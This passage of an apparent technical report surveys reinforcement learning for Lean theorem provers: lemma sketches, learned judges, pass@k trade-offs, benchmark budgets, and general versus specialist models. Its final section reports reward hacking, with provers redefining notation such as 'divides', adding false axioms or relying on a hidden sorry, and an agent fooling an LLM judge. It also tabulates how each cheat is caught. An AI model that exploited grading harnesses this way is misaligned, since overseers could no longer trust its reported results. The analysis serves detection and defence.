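theorem three_dvd (n : ℕ) : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry

theorem six_dvd (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 := two_dvd n
  have h3 := three_dvd n
  omega
```

Lean can check the last proof before anyone has proved the two lemmas. If it finds no error, the remaining task is to replace each `sorry` with a proof.

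DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a general-purpose model for such plans, but *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes a prover trained to write them itself. When the team generates training data, the model first tries to prove a theorem in one piece, then with Lean's feedback, and writes a sketch only if both fail. A program checks that the sketch compiles with `sorry` and that the main theorem is unchanged. The model then tries to prove the lemmas one at a time, again with feedback, and may use earlier lemmas to prove later ones. With 32 attempts per problem, sketches raised the finished model's PutnamBench score from 10.4% to 28.9%. This comparison used the same model with and without sketches, so it measures the benefit of sketches at test time, not of training on them.

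*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to break theorems into lemmas, and that doing so helps training get past plateaus. One reason is that the lemmas act as new training problems, as in DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but here the model produces them during reinforcement learning.

A sketch can compile and still be useless, because one of its lemmas may be false or may simply restate the theorem. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) presents a program-verification system that tests lemmas on up to 1,000 random inputs and discards any with a counterexample. If the sketch above claimed that 4 divides the product, the test would soon find that n = 1 gives 6, which isn't divisible by 4. But random testing can't reject a lemma that is true and just as hard as the original theorem. The system also rewards the model for the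 quality of its decompositions, so its measure of quality has to detect such lemmas.

### Learned judges beside the checker

Lean can't tell which of two failed proofs had the better idea, so some researchers hope that a language model can. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, tested a simpler skill, which is telling a correct Lean proof from an incorrect one. They assembled 250 pairs from miniF2F problems, with 50 for each of five kinds of incorrect proof:

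- a correct proof with one small but fatal change
- a wrong proof with comments that justify the mistake
- Python code in place of a Lean proof
- a proof with an error typical of language models
- a long, sophisticated-looking proof that doesn't work

To score on a pair, a judge had to choose the correct proof in both orders of presentation, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 59.8%. The best specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, scored only 24.4%, so being able to write proofs evidently doesn't make a model good at judging them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it mostly chose whichever proof it saw first.

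Models trained as judges easily detected the Python code, but some almost always misjudged the long proofs. CompassJudger-14B scored 100% on the Python code and 2% on the long proofs. A prover rewarded by such a judge could learn to write long proofs that look impressive but fail. Milikic and colleagues' predictor of Lean's verdicts carries the same risk.

Newer models may well score higher, but it's uncertain how much that would help. Lean already separates correct proofs from incorrect ones, so a useful judge would have to rank the incorrect ones. Ulusan and colleagues leave open whether a better score on their benchmark leads to better reinforcement learning.

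Narozniak, Biau and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Feedback for Lean Theorem Proving*, use a language model's criticism without turning it into a score. In their method, Feedback Distillation, the prover makes an attempt y at a theorem x. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the attempt and Lean's output and writes up to three short instructions F(y), such as to avoid a certain tactic. A second copy of the prover, the teacher, receives these instructions in its prompt. For each position in the original attempt, the program compares the next-token probabilities of the teacher, π′, with those of the prover, π. Training then reduces the loss

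L = Σₜ KL( π′(· | x, F(y), y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

where KL is the measure of divergence introduced with GRPO. The prover learns to write as it would have written with the advice, but without seeing it. In one example, it wrote the symbol π where the teacher gave a probability of 98% to "Real", the start of the number's full name in Mathlib. The update therefore concentrates on the mistake instead of penalizing the whole attempt, and it works even if every attempt at the theorem fails.

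The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model that was weak at Lean, on 10,000 statements from Lean Workbook. On 256 held-out statements, GRPO alone reached a pass@1 of 59%, while Feedback Distillation followed by GRPO reached 75%. The model trained with Feedback Distillation also wrote more varied proofs, so it gained more from additional attempts than a GRPO model with a similar pass@1.

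Some of the 16-point gain comes from Claude's knowledge of Lean, which GRPO alone can't use. When a frozen copy of the prover wrote the advice instead, the combination still beat GRPO alone, but by less. Giving the teacher Lean's raw output worked better than the prover's own advice and worse than Claude's. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) suggests that raw messages are weak feedback because they show that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure. Training was unstable, and Narozniak and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't yet match those of the best large-scale provers.

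### Progress that leads nowhere

A reward for intermediate steps is only useful if those steps bring the proof closer to completion. Lean can check that a step is valid, but many valid steps make no progress. The line `have : 1 = 1 := rfl`, for example, is valid almost anywhere in a tactic proof. If the reward were 1 for a completed proof plus 0.05 for each valid step, a failed attempt with 30 such lines would earn 1.5, while a correct one-line proof would earn 1.05.

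Kim and Yun avoid this by giving negative scores to all the steps of a failed proof, and the average length of their model's proofs stayed stable. A failed proof still scores slightly better if it postpones its first error, as the Olympiad attempt did with its nine special cases. Their scoring also has the side effect of penalizing a timeout slightly less than a mistake, because tactics in a proof that exceeds the time limit score 0.

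In theory, training can reward progress without changing which proofs are best. One method assigns each partial proof s a value Φ(s) and adds Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) to the reward for each step. Over an attempt of N steps, these bonuses add up to Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). All attempts at a theorem start from the same s₀, so if Φ is 0 for every finished attempt, they all receive the same total bonus, and padding a proof with extra steps doesn't increase it.

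Ideally, Φ would be the probability that the model can complete the partial proof. The nine special cases in the Olympiad attempt would then have earned almost no reward, because they hardly improved its chances. Lean can't calculate this probability, though, and estimating it by sampling many continuations would take a lot of compute. Kim and Yun describe their scores as a rough substitute and don't claim that the theoretical guarantee applies.

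Repair and lemmas avoid most of this risk if the only reward is Lean's verdict on the finished proof. A useless lemma or pointless revision gets no reward by itself, though it may be reinforced if the proof succeeds. But the reward remains sparse, since an attempt with millions of tokens of edits and error messages would still receive only a single 1 or 0.

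## Measuring what each stage adds

To measure what one stage of training adds, researchers have to test the model just before and just after that stage. Xin and colleagues did this in 2024 for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, allowing 128 attempts per problem in each test.

| Model | miniF2F test | ProofNet test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with three sample proofs in its prompt | 29.7% | 9.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 50.4% | 15.9% |
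| After reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 18.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning let the model prove about 50 more of miniF2F's 244 test problems, and reinforcement learning let it prove about three more after that. On ProofNet's 186 test problems, the gains were about twelve and four.

Each stage also reduced the number of attempts needed to reach a given score. On ProofNet, the base model needed 3,200 attempts per problem to reach 15.6%, about what the supervised model reached with 128, so supervised fine-tuning cut the attempts needed by a factor of roughly 25. Reinforcement learning cut them by much less. On miniF2F, the final model solved 50.0% with 32 attempts, and the supervised model needed between 64 and 128 to match it.

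These figures may understate how much learning from Lean's verdicts matters. Much of the supervised data came from expert iteration, so the gain credited to the supervised stage includes a good deal of learning from verdicts. The supervised stage was also far larger, and reinforcement learning used only theorems from the supervised training set. Finally, pass@128 barely rises when the model improves on problems it already solves fairly often.

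Still, small gains from reinforcement learning were common at the time. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gained less than two points on miniF2F with each of their two starting models. They thought much larger gains were possible, because DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, could solve all the miniF2F problems in ordinary language.

### Longer reasoning and longer training

Later provers reason at length before they write any Lean. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) started from two general-purpose Qwen3 models and fine-tuned them on proofs and reasoning produced by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It then fine-tuned them on corrections of failed proofs and on new problems of suitable difficulty, and finished with reinforcement learning. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, solved 84.6% of the miniF2F test with 32 attempts per problem, slightly more than the 671-billion-parameter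 model that had produced much of its training data.

They also tested the larger model at several points during reinforcement learning, up to step 90. Its pass@1 rose throughout. Its pass@32 levelled off when it wrote each proof without revising it, but kept rising when it could read Lean's errors and correct its draft. Lin and colleagues suggest that the supervised stage had included too few good corrections, so the model had more left to learn from reinforcement learning. This would also explain why the models in earlier sections that had already learned from large amounts of proof data gained so little from reinforcement learning.

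*Seed-Prover 1.5* reports the longest reinforcement learning run with published curves. The model submits one lemma at a time to Lean, searches Mathlib and runs Python programs. Over more than 1,000 steps, the share of training attempts that succeeded rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. A rise like this can come from memorising the training theorems, so the team also tested the model on 200 PutnamBench problems, and its score there rose too.

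The average attempt also shrank, from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000 and from 15 tool calls to 10. Later versions of the model searched Mathlib less often but proved more, probably because they had memorized some of its theorems. Attempts longer than 32,000 tokens still failed more often than they succeeded.

At its best checkpoint, this one model proved 359 PutnamBench problems. Its predecessor had proved 331 with a search that used much more compute. The cold start and the new tools contributed to that improvement, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But the scores on the 200 problems come from one model in one environment and rose with training alone, which is good evidence that DeepSeek's gain of one or two points in 2024 was not a general limit.

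### New proofs or more frequent ones

Researchers disagree about what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Some think the model mostly learns to write frequently the proofs it already wrote occasionally. Others think it learns to prove theorems it could not prove before.

A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so every proof has some chance of appearing, even if it is one in a billion. In practice, the dispute over what the original model "could not" prove is about theorems it would not prove within any feasible number of attempts.

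Researchers test this by comparing pass@k before and after training for large values of k. Suppose a test has 100 theorems. Before training, the model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at each of 50 theorems, on 1% of its attempts at each of another 30, and never on the remaining 20. Training raises the 20% to 60% but lowers the 1% to 0.1%.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.3% | 58.2% | 80.0% |
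| After training | 30.0% | 50.9% | 69.2% |

Training tripled the model's pass@1, but the original model does better with many attempts, so pass@1 alone is a misleading measure of improvement. If training had instead taught the model to prove some of the last 20 theorems without forgetting the others, the trained model would have stayed ahead at every k.

The reinforcement-learning runs by He and colleagues and by Milikic and colleagues, described earlier, followed the pattern in the table. Lin and colleagues report the same trade-off, with a drop in pass@32, both late in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning. So the narrowing can happen with either method when a model trains for a long time on its own successes.

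Xin and colleagues argue from tests with up to 102,400 attempts per problem that reinforcement learning in Lean produced a "genuine enhancement" of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's abilities. In *DeepSeekMath*, by contrast, reinforcement learning on ordinary-language mathematics had mainly made correct answers more frequent.

| Attempts per problem | miniF2F, supervised | miniF2F, reinforced | ProofNet test, supervised | ProofNet test, reinforced |
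|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.4% | 51.6% | 15.9% | 18.2% |
| 3,200 | 53.3% | 54.9% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| 25,600 | 55.8% | 58.4% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 102,400 | 57.4% | 60.2% | – | – |

The miniF2F results support the view that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen the supervised model, because the reinforced model's lead grows with the number of attempts, which sharpening alone would not produce. The ProofNet results don't support it, because the lead shrinks and then disappears. On all of ProofNet, including the validation half used in supervised training, the supervised model was slightly ahead at 25,600 attempts, with 22.9% against 22.6%. The differences are small on both benchmarks. The largest lead on miniF2F is seven problems, and the model had only one run at that budget.

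The difference between the benchmarks may come from the training theorems. Zhang and colleagues found that several widely used Lean training sets covered miniF2F's topics well and ProofNet's poorly. A model may learn to prove new theorems of the kind it practises on but only become more reliable on other kinds.

Polu and colleagues' experiment on generated inequalities is also evidence that training can add new ability, because training on easier inequalities enabled the model to prove some of the hardest ones and extra sampling did not.

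*Seed-Prover 1.5* describes another way to do this. The team dropped every theorem that the supervised model could not prove under any prompt, but kept those it could prove only after reading a summary of its earlier failures. They then trained the model to prove these theorems without the summary.

Narrowing seems to be a common but avoidable side effect of training on verdicts. He and colleagues countered it with a reward for unlikely proofs. Lin and colleagues used a simpler remedy, averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the model it started from. As they gave the starting model more weight, pass@1 fell, while pass@32 first rose and then fell. They chose a mixture near the pass@32 peak and applied the averaging after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning.

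Narrowing also matters less than it used to. It most harms provers that make thousands of short, independent attempts. Recent provers make a few very long attempts and correct their mistakes along the way, so the reliability of each attempt matters more.

### Scores and budgets in 2026

By July 2026, Mistral AI's Leanstral 1.5 had solved every problem in both halves of miniF2F and 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. It had also solved 87 of the 100 problems in FATE-H, a graduate-level algebra benchmark, and 34 of the 100 in FATE-X, its doctoral-level counterpart. In August, Aleph Prover solved every PutnamBench problem.

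The next table lists published PutnamBench results with their budgets. An H20-day is one Nvidia H20 chip running for a day. The benchmark grew from 644 to 672 problems while these results were being published.

| System | Problems solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, with corrections | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Seed-Prover, light setting | 201 | – |
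| Seed-Prover, medium setting | 331 | 18 H20-days |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, prover alone | 359 | 8 attempts, each with up to 8 rounds |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 580 | 10 H20-days |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 | 8 attempts of up to 4 million tokens |
| Aleph Prover | 672 | 74 dollars on average |

The budget alone can change a score greatly, so this table should not be read as a ranking of models. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports 201 problems solved in its light setting, and running the medium setting on the rest brought the total to 331. Leanstral's scores varied even more. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 44 problems (7%) when each attempt could use 50,000 tokens, 244 with 200,000, 493 with a million and 587 (87%) with 4 million.

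The budgets are also hard to convert into one another. An attempt by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 was one proof of at most 2,048 tokens. For Goedel-Prover-V2, the limit was 30,000 tokens, or 40,000 with two rounds of correction. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, a single attempt can take 64,000 tokens and 28 tool calls. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* instead multiplies the number of parallel attempts by the average number of tool calls. Eight attempts by Leanstral can use up to 32 million tokens, nearly 500 times the limit for 32 attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.

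Revisions also make attempt counts harder to compare. When Lin and colleagues gave Goedel-Prover-V2 a longer context and up to five revisions per attempt, it solved 92.7% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, compared with 92.2% for 8,192 attempts without revisions. But those 32 attempts could include up to 192 drafts.

Even with a common unit, results are hard to compare when systems are tested on different problems. Mistral points out that Leanstral solved seven more PutnamBench problems than Seed-Prover 1.5, but Leanstral's total is out of 672 and Seed-Prover 1.5's is out of 660, so Seed-Prover 1.5 solved a slightly larger share (87.9% against 87.4%). *Seed-Prover 1.5* lists AlphaProof's 56.1% beside its own score, although AlphaProof's figure comes from only 189 Putnam problems. Some systems also receive a proof in ordinary language to work from. Some teams replace faulty benchmark statements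 or reject invalid proofs that others accept, which later sections discuss.

Cost in dollars is the most useful common measure, though it depends on prices as well as computation. Mistral AI reports that Leanstral costs about 4 dollars per PutnamBench problem and estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5 costs at least 300. Mistral's figure for Aleph Prover is 54 to 68 dollars, somewhat less than the average Aleph's developer reports. On these figures, the 85 problems Leanstral did not solve are expensive to solve.

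A rough count of tokens suggests that larger token budgets don't explain all the progress since 2024. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 60.2% of miniF2F with 102,400 attempts per problem. He and colleagues found that over 99.5% of the supervised version's outputs fitted into 512 tokens, so those attempts used at most about 50 million tokens per problem. Leanstral's limit on PutnamBench, a much harder test, was 32 million. The two models also use a similar number of parameters for each token, 7 billion and 6 billion respectively, though a token in a very long attempt takes more compute to process. Leanstral achieves far more with a similar number of tokens, probably because it can use them to correct a proof instead of starting again.

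### Specialist and general models

Leanstral and most of the other provers in this report are specialists trained to write Lean. General-purpose models have improved so much that this training may no longer be necessary.

The argument for specialized models relies partly on a comparison in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* in which every model had 32 attempts per problem. The first four models in the table are general-purpose.

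| Model | miniF2F test | ProofNet test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.9% | 20.4% | 5.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 76.6% | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.6% | 35.0% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, whole proofs | 84.4% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, tools and sketches | 93.9% | 47.3% | 28.9% |

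The Meituan LongCat Team concludes that general models do significantly worse, and that skill in formal proof doesn't simply emerge from general reasoning or coding ability. The miniF2F scores support this, but results on the other benchmarks are mixed. On ProofNet, Claude beat every specialist that had to write whole proofs without tools. On PutnamBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialist of about the same size. The team also warns that unreliable connections to the closed models may have lowered those models' scores. LongCat-Flash-Prover leads clearly only when it can use Lean's feedback and split proofs into lemmas, which the general models in this test could not do.

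Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, gave a general model those advantages. LEAP is a program that runs Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any fine-tuning for Lean, through the following procedure:

1. The model writes an argument for the current goal in ordinary language, translates it into Lean, and revises it in response to Lean's errors.
2. If this fails, it plans a set of lemmas and writes a Lean sketch that proves the goal from them.
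3. Lean checks the sketch, and the model, in the role of reviewer, judges whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the goal.
4. The program adds accepted lemmas to a graph of goals and applies the same procedure to each. If a plan fails, it goes back and tries another.

A goal in the graph can have several plans, and the model proves the goal by proving all the lemmas in any one of them. Plans can share a lemma, so the model doesn't have to prove it twice.

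LEAP solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam exam in Lean within two runs. On its own, Gemini solved none of them in 128 attempts, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B also solved none. Kung and colleagues also tested several systems on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that they had Lean experts formalize. Numina-Lean-Agent, one of the rivals, is a coding agent for Lean that also uses general models. Hilbert combines Gemini with Goedel-Prover-V2, and Aristotle has its own specialised prover.

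| System | Basic set (30 problems) | Advanced set (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, 128 attempts | 10.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Hilbert | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| Aristotle | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% |

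Three of these systems use Gemini as their only model but score 20%, 43% and 83% on the basic set, so the surrounding program makes a large difference. The choice of model matters too, since adding Claude raised Numina-Lean-Agent's score from 43% to 77%.

On its own, Gemini had trouble getting a long Lean proof right in one go, which LEAP doesn't require. A lack of mathematical ideas doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, because when Kung and colleagues gave Gemini a correct proof in ordinary language to translate, it solved no more problems in 128 attempts than before. Sharing lemmas between plans also helped. Without it, LEAP solved 73.3% of the basic set and 40.0% of the advanced set. The reviewer seems to have been essential for the hardest Putnam problem, because LEAP failed in all eight runs without it. In one of those runs, the model unfolded some definitions and then folded them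 back, leaving a lemma identical to a goal it already had.

General models in such programs can also handle research mathematics. LEAP proved all nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus, a system with a specialised prover, had already solved, although Kung and colleagues did not try the problems that AlphaProof Nexus had failed to solve. The largest example is Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a team of AI agents wrote.

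So proving hard theorems in Lean no longer requires a separate specialist model. Training on Lean may still be necessary, since a general-purpose model may have seen a great deal of Lean during its own training, and even learned from Lean's verdicts. In Kung and colleagues' comparison, the specialist was a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, and the general model was much newer. A fairer test would run a current specialist and a current general model in the same program at the same cost.

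Cost is now the better argument for specialist models. Leanstral is cheap to run, and anyone can download it. A project with thousands of routine lemmas to prove has good reason to prefer such a model, even if a general model plans the work. Kung and colleagues suggest this division of labour but did not test it.

### Effects on reasoning in ordinary language

Training a model for Lean could make it worse at other tasks. To check for this, the Meituan LongCat Team tested LongCat-Flash-Prover on eight mathematics, science and programming benchmarks that don't involve Lean. They compared it with their general reasoning model, which started from the same partly trained base.

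| Benchmark | General model | LongCat-Flash-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad answers) | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| AMO-Bench, English (olympiad level) | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| AMO-Bench, Chinese (olympiad level) | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.5% | 79.2% |
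| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| OJBench (programming) | 42.2% | 41.8% |

The prover scored lower on six benchmarks and slightly higher on two, with an average loss of about 0.9 points, which the team considers acceptable. They had mixed a large amount of general data into the training to limit the loss, including conversation, coding and tool use. They don't report a version without that data, so the loss from training on Lean alone could be much larger.

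Kung and colleagues suspect that Goedel-Prover-V2 has lost, or never had, some general skills, such as interpreting error messages over many rounds. On the basic set of their benchmark, it solved 10.0% of the problems with 128 independent attempts but only 6.6% with one attempt and up to 20 revisions, while Gemini's score rose from 20.0% to 36.6%. However, Goedel-Prover-V2's decline amounts to one problem out of 30, and it had only about a sixth as many drafts in the second test. In its developers' tests, which used the format it was trained on, corrections raised the number of PutnamBench problems it solved from 43 to 57. The model can evidently use error messages in a familiar format, but may be less able to use them in a different one.

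## When the model cheats the grader during training

A rising pass rate means progress only if the passing attempts are real proofs. A model can also learn to exploit a weakness in the grading harness, a practice researchers call reward hacking. In the two best-known cases from Lean, the kernel worked correctly, but the harness accepted files in which the kernel had checked a different theorem or had not checked a complete proof.

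### A surge at step 80

The most fully documented case comes from the training of LongCat-Flash-Prover, which the Meituan LongCat Team described in March 2026. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of training attempts that passed rose sharply. The team found that the model was producing files that passed the harness without proving the intended theorems.

The harness followed existing open-source evaluation code and checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem matched the original. The model could edit everything else in the file. Provers need some of this freedom, because a long proof may require helper lemmas or extra definitions. But the model could also change the theorem's meaning without changing its text, by altering the definitions above it, or add an assumption that made the theorem easy to prove.

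To stop this, the team wrote a small parser that converts a Lean file into a syntax tree, a structured record of its commands and their parts. A new check compares the submitted file's tree with the original problem's and looks for illegitimate changes. The team suppressed the cheating by adding this check to the reward and resuming training from the earlier step-80 model.

They then had two versions of the model attempt 1,024 training problems. The hacking model came from step 100 of the original run, and the repaired model came from step 96 of the resumed run.

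| Checks passed | Hacking model (step 100) | Repaired model (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| File compiles, target theorem intact | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Both of these and the structural check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The old harness would have accepted 999 of the hacking model's proofs. The structural check rejected 713 (71%) of them. Under the old harness, the hacking model would have looked far better than the repaired model, even though the repaired model wrote 74% more proofs that passed every check. The hacking model probably cheated on many problems it could have proved honestly.

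The structural check also rejected 203 (29%) of the 702 proofs from the repaired model that the old harness would have accepted. Training had resumed from a model that had probably already begun to cheat, and 16 steps may have been too few to train this out. Some of the 203 may also be legitimate proofs with harmless additions, but the paper doesn't explain the individual rejections. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the checkpoints are four steps apart and each comes from a single run, but four steps of ordinary training are unlikely to explain a difference of 213 valid proofs.

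### Ways to pass without a proof

The team found nine patterns of cheating in the hacking model's files. They fall into four broad groups.

| Kind of cheat | What the file does | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the statement | Proves something trivial under the original theorem's name | Comparing the theorem's text with the original |
| Hiding the statement from the compiler | Makes Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem, or exempts the proof from the usual safety checks | The structural check, or confirming that Lean has recorded the theorem as an ordinary one |
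| Adding assumptions | Declares a false axiom, or introduces a contradictory hypothesis elsewhere in the file | Listing the theorem's axioms for the axiom, and the structural check for either |
| Redefining notation or context | Gives a symbol or definition in the statement a new meaning | The structural check, or comparing the compiled statements and the definitions they use |

The old harness already checked for changes to the theorem's statement. In the test of 1,024 problems, this check removed only four of the hacking model's files, because most of its cheats left the theorem's text intact.

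Changes to notation or context are particularly hard to spot. The team illustrates them with a problem from the 2025 Putnam exam. A nonempty set S of positive integers contains all positive divisors of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ for every n in S, and the task is to prove that S contains every positive integer. If the file redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other, the condition immediately puts every positive integer in S, and the proof takes a few lines. The file contains no `sorry` and no new axiom, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof because it is valid for the statement under the new definition.

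A harness can't always ban all axioms to stop a model from adding assumptions. LongCat-Flash-Prover's tree search turns already proved lemmas into axioms to keep the file short. The model may use those axioms but not add its own, so a check has to distinguish the search's axioms from the model's.

Sometimes the unwarranted assumption is already in the problem file. In ProverBench, a set of 325 problems released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 199 unsound uses of axioms or `sorry`. They point out that Lean still records a theorem whose proof is `sorry` as if it had been proved. If the harness leaves such a theorem in the file, the model can cite it as a known fact.

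### Incomplete proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The other case involves a fault in how older versions of Lean reported the result of one tactic. In 2025, Ren and colleagues reported an unexpected result on PutnamBench, where the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 13 problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not, raising the combined total from 49 to 62. In these problems, the smaller model often used Mathlib's functions for cardinal numbers (the sizes of sets, including infinite ones), while the larger model did not. They presented this as a skill the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

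At least two of the smaller model's PutnamBench proofs were incomplete. Both used `apply?`, which searches the library for a result that fits the current goal. If the search doesn't finish the proof, the tactic fills the gap with a hidden `sorry`. Lean would normally warn that the proof uses `sorry`, and the harness would reject it.

In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a second problem in the same proof could prevent this warning. Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid logical paradoxes, and the detour through cardinal numbers created a mismatch between levels. Lean then stopped before adding the theorem to its records, so the kernel never checked the proof and no error was reported. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three claimed solutions that depended on this fault, the two on PutnamBench and one on miniF2F.

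One of them concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The theorem is that if some a × b submatrix consists entirely of 1s, then ab ≤ n. The model's proof starts with the bounds a ≤ n and b ≤ n, rewrites ab in terms of cardinal numbers, and calls `apply?` to supply the inequality. That inequality is the whole theorem. The proof never uses the orthogonality of the rows, and the two bounds alone aren't enough, because if a and b both equal n, then ab is n².

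Members of the Lean community noticed the problem within days. On 30 April 2025, the day of the release, George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, wrote on the community's forum that he had asked DeepSeek for the proofs to validate them. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, said the forum discussion suggested that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense" and relied on an implicit `sorry` (InfoQ, 2025). By 5 May, members had identified the bad miniF2F proof. Jason Rute wrote on the forum that combining `apply?` with cardinal numbers was especially suspicious, and asked DeepSeek to recheck every benchmark proof it had claimed.

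Lean's developers fixed the fault in version 4.20.0. Bodla and Yang say the DeepSeek report itself linked the pattern to a fault in Lean, which suggests that a later version of the report corrected the original account. In later comparisons, the larger model solves 47 PutnamBench problems instead of 49, but it's unclear whether this fault explains the difference.

In 2026, Bodla and Yang measured how much the fault could inflate a score. They ran the 7-billion-parameter model on 659 PutnamBench problems under Lean 4.15.0, which still has the fault, and had Lean list the axioms used by every proof that compiled. They removed any proof that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that `sorry` relies on.

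| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Glazer's description was too harsh for the full set of proofs, since more than half of the solutions passed each audit. But going from 32 to 128 independent attempts added only one genuine solution, along with four false ones. Even a rare cheat can therefore raise a pass@k score substantially when k is large.

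The audit found that the false proofs were in Lean's records and depended on `sorryAx`, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe theorems that never entered the records. An audit should therefore reject a proof that depends on `sorryAx` or whose theorem is missing from the records.

It's also uncertain how much reinforcement learning contributed to this case. Ren and colleagues rewarded proofs mainly according to Lean's verdict, which could have reinforced the trick, but they published no training curve showing whether it spread. Much of the smaller model's training data came from expert iteration, which also keeps whatever Lean accepts, so it could have spread the trick just as well.

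### Why training finds these faults

Provers tend to find faults in verification during training, and they can do so without any intention to deceive. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that "RL-trained provers will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Bodla and Yang found no proof that depended on `sorryAx` from either Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a version of Kimina-Prover, although both ran under the same faulty version of Lean. Their audit doesn't rule out every kind of cheating by those models, because a list of axioms wouldn't reveal a redefined symbol.

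A language model samples its proofs at random, so it occasionally writes something odd. Suppose 31 of its 32 attempts at a hard theorem fail, and the other passes because of a fault in the harness. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +5.57 (calculated in an earlier section), the largest possible in a group of 32. The update makes every part of the attempt more likely, including the part that exploited the fault. A model that reasons at length might also plan a cheat in words, but it can learn to cheat without doing so.

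A proof of one theorem rarely works for another, but a trick such as adding a false axiom works for almost any theorem, including those the model can't prove. Those theorems normally contribute nothing to training, but once a trick occasionally works on them, the successful attempts receive some of the largest advantages. The theorems also then appear suitably difficult, so a rule that selects problems with mixed results will include them.

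Successful cheats then lower the advantage of honest attempts. Suppose that 24 of the 32 attempts at a theorem are cheats that always pass, and that four of the eight honest attempts also pass. The mean reward is 0.875, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of +0.38 and each failed one −2.65. The average advantage is +0.38 for the cheats and −1.13 for the honest attempts, so the update discourages honest proving even though it works half the time. This could explain why the hacking version of LongCat-Flash-Prover wrote fewer valid proofs than the repaired one.

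The same process can make cheating surge suddenly after a long period in which nothing seems wrong. If cheats begin as one attempt in 10,000 and each training step multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.5, they make up less than 1% of attempts for the first 11 steps, about 9% after 17 steps and about 90% after 28. The growth rate here is an assumption, but any steady rate gives a similar curve.

### Cheating with other graders

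Similar problems have appeared outside theorem proving. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper for AI agents, describes reinforcement learning with a grader that relied partly on a language model's judgement. On search tasks, the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its answers, which caused the judge to accept wrong ones. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the answers that didn't depend on the task.

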